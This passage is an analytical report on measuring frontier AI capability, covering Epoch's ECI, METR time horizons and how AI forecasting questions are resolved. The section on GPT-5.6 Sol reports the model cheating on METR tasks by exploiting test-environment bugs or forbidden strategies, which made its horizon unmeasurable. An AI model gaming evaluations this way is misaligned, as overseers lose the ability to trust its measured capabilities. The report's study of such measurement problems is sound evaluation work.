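Comparing the 2025 paper with the September 2026 data gives an idea of how large these changes are. Converting the paper's values to the ECI scale with the same two anchor models makes the editions comparable. For the 15 other models whose values appear in both, the average change is 0.9 points and the largest is 2.3. These five include that largest change:

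| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI points | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.5 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |

The index is stable enough to show that GPT-4 is far behind the other four models, but not to rank those four reliably. Among them, o3-mini fell from first to last although its own value hardly changed. Some of the changes may come from Epoch's switch to Bayesian statistics, or from its use of the best score at any effort setting, whereas the paper rated both Claude models at a single setting.

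The comparison can't isolate how much the choice of benchmarks matters, because the models, the scores and the method also changed. Ho and colleagues tried different minimum numbers of scores per model and found very similar results, but the choice of benchmarks matters more for individual models with few scores. As a rough guide, suppose a model did 5 points better on one benchmark than its average across all of them. Dropping that benchmark would lower the model's value by about 1.7 points if the model has four scores, but by only 0.3 points if it has twenty.

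Choosing benchmarks still involves judgment. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new information. Their collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at those will score higher than it might on a broader set.

### An average as the alternative

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted average of scores on tests that Artificial Analysis chooses and runs. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every fully tested model under much the same conditions, so a developer can't improve its position by withholding a score. Readers can also work out how each test contributed to the total, which is hard with the ECI.

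The drawback is that the scale changes with each version. Suppose an index averages three tests, and a model scores 90%, 80% and 70%, for an index score of 80. The index's owner then replaces the first test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which the model scores 30%. The index score falls to 60 although the model hasn't changed, so a chart that mixed the two versions would show a drop in ability that never happened. The ECI would give the new test a higher difficulty, so the model's score would not have to change much.

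Artificial Analysis can avoid the problem by rerunning older models on the new version, as long as their developers still offer them. Its index is often better for comparing this month's models, because all the results come from one source. The ECI is more useful for comparisons over several years.

### The trend and the evidence for a speed-up

In its latest analysis, Epoch AI fits straight lines through the models that set a new ECI record on release, separating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from non-reasoning models. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

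As of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the record it had set in June. If the trend continues, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175.

Epoch AI's estimates of the recent pace have been fairly consistent. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. These analyses mostly share the same data, so their agreement shows that the result holds across different ways of dividing up the period but doesn't independently confirm it.

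The first test for an acceleration was weak. Ho and colleagues wrote a program to look for a change in pace, and it found one in April 2024, when the rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. When they ran the program on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record and checks how well each one predicts the later part. It found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

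Those three measures overlap, because the mathematics index uses several benchmarks that are also in the ECI. They also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't specifically trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. The acceleration is therefore well supported for mathematics and programming, but much less certain elsewhere.

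Even for the ECI, the size of the speed-up depends on uncertain early values. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4 were at the bottom of that range, a straight line from it to GPT-4.5 would give non-reasoning models a rate of 8.6 points a year instead of about 6. The later rate would still be faster, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of more than 2.

Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the difference. If it inflated every record-setting model's score by the same amount, it would raise the whole trend line without making it steeper. To turn a true rate of 6 points a year into a measured 14, the inflation would have to grow by 8 points a year. In the earlier calculation, hiding the worst half of eight results added only 3.6 points in total.

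Training aimed at benchmarks is a more serious concern, because companies can put more effort into it each year and inflate scores further. Outsiders who rerun the same tests would get the same inflated scores, so Epoch AI's own evaluations can't remove this bias. Epoch acknowledges that it may overestimate some models for this reason, and cites some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, open models are further behind closed ones than their ECI values suggest.

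## Measuring capability by the length of tasks models complete

METR's time horizon expresses capability in the working time of a skilled person, a more familiar unit than ECI points, which have no meaning outside the index. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. METR (2026) says it is commonly misread as how long the model can work unattended. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results.

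### From human timings to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, a person takes 3 seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 8 hours to speed up a trading tool by writing custom code for graphics chips.

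METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and pays bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. If METR has no time from a successful attempt, a researcher estimates the task's length.

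Each model then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a graded score instead, which counts as a pass if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve, then:

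chance of success = σ( β × log₂(h / t) )

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the logarithm has base 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length. METR bases difficulty on the human timings, whereas the ECI's difficulty estimates come from the models' scores.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. Setting β × log₂(h / t) to that value and solving for t gives:

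80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/β)

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4. This gives a shallow curve, which predicts a 60% success rate on tasks half as long as the 50% horizon and 40% on tasks twice as long. With a curve this shallow, a small change in success rates causes a large change in the horizon.

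### The trend and its corrections

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of frontier models doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 and compared doubling times on the two suites:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
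| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row of the right-hand column uses the original results for models from before 2023.) The choice of starting year greatly affects the estimated growth rate. A doubling time of 131 days means horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, while 89 days means about seventeenfold. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year.

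The choice of tasks also affects the estimated task length for the same model. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. Lower estimates for the old models and higher ones for the recent models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

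All these figures predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026. Its program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow, raising the strongest models' 50% horizons and generally lowering 80% horizons. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so the correction can't have changed the pace much. Later estimates are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review gave a doubling time of four months, close to the figure for models since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated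 the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models' time horizons grew through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be due to how little the difficulty of tasks rose with their length. The growth since then is more impressive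 than the steady doubling time suggests, because difficulty rises faster with length for these longer tasks.

### Where the tasks run out

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. The estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on a few tasks whose lengths are mostly educated guesses, and the intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

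METR used Opus 4.6 to show how much a horizon estimate can depend on the analyst's choices. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, lowers the model's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks.

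In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten its curve, which therefore falls to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours, as it should for a better model.

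The human times add further error. METR estimates that a single timing has an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that a researcher's estimate has the same chance of being within a factor of four. The tasks listed as the longest in the suite probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length. Allowing for this could lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the reduction.

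*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals for GPT-4's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizons overlap substantially even though the second model is plainly better. This is a fair objection to quoting a single horizon. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the gap between them is more certain than the separate intervals suggest. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's value.

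By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite's tasks can't separate a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, so a plateau or missing point on the chart after May is not evidence of a slowdown. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, was within the range the suite can measure.

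METR updated the plot on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

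### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

The longest tasks carry so much weight that cheating on a few of them can change a model's horizon completely. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this often enough in the June evaluation that METR obtained three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
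|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten 8-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if METR excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.4, the corresponding 50% horizons are about 4, 13 and 35 hours, so the treatment of three attempts changes the result almost ninefold. In a real fit, the slope also changes, which can spread the horizons further.

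Each of the three rules can bias the estimate of Sol's ability. Counting the tasks on which it cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly had it not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer key. Leaving them out would be fair if Sol cheated at random, but a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't do. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

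Even Sol's rank depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. Either of the other values would put it well ahead of Opus 4.6. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a harness that led to less cheating might have produced a usable number.

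### Estimating a horizon that nobody has measured

Many models have no METR time horizon. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

Analysts fill such gaps with a capability index. They take the models that have both an index score and a horizon, fit a straight line, and read off the missing value:

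log₂(horizon) = a + b × index score

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. If one model has an 80% horizon of one hour, a model that scores ten points higher should have one of about four hours. This conversion magnifies errors in the index. The uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI is 6.5 points wide, so the horizon at the top is about 2.5 times the horizon at the bottom, before allowing for any error in the rule itself.

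In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's result for Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's AECI to infer that the model had a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. He noted that 40 hours was longer than any task in the suite, and called the 80% horizon a key thing to watch.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about half of Todd's estimate. Its 50% horizon of at least 16 hours is consistent with his estimate of 40 hours but doesn't confirm it. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so Todd expected roughly a fivefold improvement, and METR measured a bit under threefold. The index correctly indicated a large jump but overstated it by almost one doubling, or roughly four months of progress.

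This is one test of one model, and METR's own value is uncertain, so the index method may be more or less accurate than this result suggests. Estimates are also hardest for a model above all those used to fit the line, because the relationship may change beyond that range. An error of a factor of two is too large to answer Todd's question of whether progress had just sped up, but the method can still distinguish a model that completes one-hour tasks from one that completes ten-hour tasks.

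Another way to estimate Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is to start from its measured 80% horizon and assume a slope for the curve relating success rate to task length. The slope METR fitted to Opus 4.6 gives about 32 hours. METR also tried a steeper slope shared by all models, which predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did. That slope gives about 16 hours. The estimates differ twofold only because they assume different slopes.

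### The 50% bar and the tidy tasks

One objection to the 50% horizon is that few people would delegate work to an assistant that fails half the time. METR replies that the 80% horizon shows much the same trend, doubling every 213 days in the original study, compared with 212 for the 50% horizon. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

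The 50% horizon works for tracking the trend, but the 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who needs reliability. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is only slightly longer than the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model does reliably can therefore get better results than the average.

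Critics also question the human timings. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the testers are a very small and biased sample drawn from METR's peers. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, but the objection is a serious one for the longest tasks, because only five of the 31 were timed. ErnestScribbler estimates that an error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally would not change the doubling time. But if stronger testers took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and METR would be underestimating the growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

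The objection that the tasks are too tidy is harder to answer. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict.

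METR's main defence is that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. That is good evidence against a plateau within the range METR tested, but none of the tasks was as messy as ordinary research. The November update tested models on work that messy. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

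Familiarity with a project also matters. When METR tested people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of real research tasks that take two to four hours, whereas METR's curve for the older Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% on a three-hour task. The effect of familiarity may help explain this gap.

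## How forecasters settle questions when no official result exists

After a forecasting question's deadline, someone has to rule on the outcome, even if nobody has tested the strongest model. Forecasters call this resolving the question. It requires a definite answer, whereas METR could report a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and leave the exact length open.

### What the rules have to settle

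The question "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" is ambiguous. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from four professional competitions, and a model either solves a puzzle or doesn't, but the question doesn't specify how many attempts a model gets, whose scores count, or what happens if a tester skips some of the puzzles.

The prediction market Manifold asked *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* It copied the rules from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which had asked the same question in a survey of forecasts for 2025. Under these rules, a system counts only if running it costs no more than paying a person to do the task equally well, and if it has no unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. It may make up to ten attempts at each puzzle, because human teams can usually submit more than one answer. If training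 on the puzzles has substantially raised a score, the organizers can adjust or reject it.

The limit on attempts varies by benchmark. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) accepted the best of 128 attempts on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On SWE-bench Verified it accepted only single attempts, because working programmers can't check their fixes against the hidden tests. It therefore rejected OpenAI's December 2024 score of 71.7% for o3, which was the best of five attempts.

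Forecasters also disagree about whose scores to accept. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued about a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for o3-mini. One trader said that this was more than double Epoch AI's result and that companies' own scores were worthless. Another replied that OpenAI had used more computing power and a better harness, which the rules allowed. An earlier market had already paid out on the 32%. On a related Manifold market, the creator was still undecided in November 2025 whether to use Epoch's result or the highest reported one.

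Some rules include a fallback in case a source disappears. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam by December 31st 2025?* names one leaderboard and allows a consensus of reliable sources if that leaderboard is out of date. This fallback doesn't help if nobody has tested a model.

The cut-off date can apply to a model's release or to the publication of its score. Under Manifold's rules for AI Digest's 2026 FrontierMath question, the resolver may count a model released in 2026 but tested later, provided the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, the harness should have been available in 2026. Without such a rule, a model released in late December would count only if somebody tested it within days.

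### The 2025 survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. AI Digest recruited them through X, its newsletter and its organizers' networks. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

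The forecasters were mostly people who already followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, so their accuracy shows little about how well other experts would have done. Within the group, though, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
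| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution, so a model can score above 1. "After o3" means the best scores known after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, partway through the survey. The SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath scores are OpenAI's results for o3, but the 0.61 on RE-Bench is METR's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch includes o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified as a starting value even though the organizers had ruled it out.

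The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the right answer, partly by luck. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. The median forecast was about 30 points too low in the first group and about 10 points too high in the second, and these errors offset each other when the groups were pooled.

The FrontierMath figures also come from different testers. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch measured the final 40.7%. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so the record rose by about 22 points on Epoch's measurements, or about 17 from OpenAI's figure.

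Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. That is good calibration, although five related questions in a single year are a small test.

### How firm the answers are

The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the original seven tasks. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. An average of 1.13 over five tasks is a total of 5.65, so the score on all seven would be:

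seven-task score = (5.65 + the two missing scores) / 7

To match the forecast of 1.1, Gemini would have to average about 1.03 on the other two tasks. Its overall score would be 0.81 if it had made no progress on either, and could be as high as 1.53 if it had reached the survey's estimated ceiling on both. The forecast may well have been accurate, but the five-task result isn't enough to confirm that it was within 0.03 of the actual score.

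Epoch points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini if someone had tested them. If so, the true record was higher and the forecast was too low.

The survey listed 35%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the best score on Cybench, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% rather than 62% if the survey had used the higher score. The wrong starting value could explain about half of the 20-point error, if people made their forecasts by adding an expected gain to it.

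The survey had a similar problem with revenue. It gave a combined $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch puts the end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

The final Cybench score of 82% is probably too low under the survey's own rules, which allowed ten attempts. It matches the result that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a single-attempt average on 39 of the 40 puzzles. A higher score would put the forecast even further off. The missing puzzle matters less, since counting it as a failure would lower the score to 80% and counting it as a success would raise it to 82.5%.

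Epoch first gave the OSWorld answer as 66.3% and changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The note recording the change doesn't explain it. With the new answer, the median forecast was about 13 points too low instead of about 6. Epoch had described that forecast as fairly close, but it became the second-largest miss among the four percentage scores.

OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, also changed during the year. An update in July 2025 altered most of the benchmark's tasks, about 10% of which depend on live websites. Companies didn't always specify which version they used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first called its test "OSWorld", but Anthropic later changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified", the name of the updated benchmark. AI Digest had avoided this problem by limiting its Cybench question to the 40 puzzles published in August 2024.

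### The expectation that companies would hide cyber scores

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on hacking puzzles might also be good at real attacks and would attract scrutiny. Others gave little weight to the existing trend and thought the puzzles were hard.

The first group was forecasting two things at once:

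chance of a high published score = chance that a model can achieve it × chance that someone then publishes it

For example, a forecaster who was 80% sure that a model could score at least 80%, and 70% sure that its developer would publish the result, should have put the chance of a published score that high at 56%. A low forecast could therefore reflect doubt about the models or about the companies. The survey asked only for the combined probability, so it's impossible to separate the two from the forecasts alone.

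Anthropic put the Opus 4.5 score in the system card, so fear of scrutiny didn't stop it from reporting the result. In a separate post, it had already highlighted the "striking improvement" of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark.

The question asked for the highest score, so one company's published result was enough to settle it. That result doesn't show that other companies published theirs. Suppose four companies each had a model capable of scoring 82%, and each had an independent 50% chance of publishing its result. The chance that at least one would publish is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

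In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. OpenAI had, however, reported a 58% score for o3 on its own set of professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI may have been avoiding an unwelcome comparison, or it may just have preferred its own test.

I think the low starting value and the neglect of the trend are better supported explanations for the error than the mistaken belief about secrecy. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 70.3%. Only eight people had made forecasts, but their median suggests that a higher forecast was reasonable at the time.

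### A category that disappeared

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. At the time, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would reach "high" by the end of 2025.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system with one that left out persuasion. The company said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. The question could no longer be answered, so the organizers left it unresolved and didn't score anyone's forecast on it.

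The new system also treated biological and chemical risks differently. In May, the organizers expected to declare the CBRN question ambiguous too, but they resolved it as Yes after OpenAI rated later models "high" under the new system. That is a sensible reading of what the question was meant to measure, but it required the organizers to treat the old and new categories as equivalent. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions avoided this problem because OpenAI had raised both ratings before it switched systems.

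Questions like these depend on the company both to set the rating and to keep issuing it. If the organizers had named an outside test of persuasion as a fallback, they could still have resolved the question after the rating was dropped, although the test would have measured something slightly different.

### Predicting a score statistically

When a score is missing, a statistical model can at least estimate it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark results in two steps, using little more than release dates. They first fitted a straight line to the Arena ratings (which they call Elo) of the best models at each date. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

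rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers that the program estimates from past results, and σ is the logistic function used in the ECI.

Suppose models rated 1300 score 40% on a benchmark and models rated 1400 score 60%. If the best rating is now 1400 and rises by 150 points a year, the best model a year from now should be rated 1550. The curve then predicts a score of about 84%. The straight line would predict 90% and would soon go past 100%.

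This approach suits closed models, because most of them have a release date and an Arena rating even when their developers don't disclose how much computing power they used in training. It works less well for a model that never appears on Arena. Forecasters can still estimate its rating from its release date, but only by assuming that the model is on trend, and whether it is on trend is often what people want to find out.

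Pimpale and colleagues checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. On six question-and-answer benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing the Arena rating with a summary of other benchmark results lowered the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but many closed models lacked the necessary results. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the check is little evidence of how large errors would be a year ahead.

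"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" forecasts scores on three agentic benchmarks for January 2026. Its "low-elicitation" forecasts assume a simple harness, and its "high-elicitation" forecasts assume the best public harness. Scores can differ widely between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

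| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None given | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts did slightly better than the survey on both benchmarks, though the paper came out a few weeks after the survey closed. The formula's forecasts and the respondents' forecasts were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. An expectation that companies would hide their results can't explain the formula's error on Cybench, which weakens the case that this expectation caused the respondents' error.

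The RE-Bench forecast was much too low. It was based on only eight models, and METR had made little effort to get their best performance, so comparing the forecast with the best result of 2025 is a little unfair. The method also made no allowance for reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both factors could make their forecasts too low.

Missing results make even these forecasts hard to check. The paper forecast that the best Cybench score would reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. But Anthropic tested it on only 35 of the 40 puzzles. Its score on all 40 could be as low as 87.5%, so the result doesn't show that a model passed 90% before the interval began.

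Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the same 35 puzzles, seven points above its score on 39, so the choice of puzzles matters. A score on a subset is safe to use only if the tester left puzzles out for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

### How other projects deal with missing results

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. The benchmark questions run to the end of the year, so they have no final answers yet. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision on how they resolve, as he did in 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he says he kept his name off the 2025 leaderboard for this reason. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen placed 10th and 16th out of 413. There is no sign that these ties influenced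 his rulings, but a resolver with no connection to the contestants would be better when so many rulings involve judgment.

A forecaster can also plan for a measurement to fail. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, published her 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to pin down, but probably about 40 hours in reality. This is more informative than a single number because it separates what models can do from what METR can measure. Her concern had proved justified by May, when METR had reported a horizon only as "at least 16 hours."

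For some questions with no official measure, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asks respondents to predict what the other panellists will eventually say. The panel began in June 2025 and surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports three completed rounds, on general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption.

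A question settled by a panel's opinion can always resolve, provided the panel continues, but panellists who can't see inside AI companies may all be wrong. The answers are also easy to misread. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the institute had presented the predicted share of panellists choosing a scenario as the probability of that scenario. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't the same as giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

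Metaculus also hosted the 2025 survey's questions, but few people answered them. Its RE-Bench question (2024) had 16 forecasters. In mid-2026, months after it was due to resolve, the question still showed an estimate of 0.933 and no resolution. The Cybench question also showed only a final estimate, 82.6% from nine people. That is close to the survey's 82%, but the Metaculus forecasters could update their answers throughout 2025, so their estimate isn't comparable with a forecast from the start of the year. Leaving a question open avoids a dubious ruling, but nobody learns how accurate the forecasts were.

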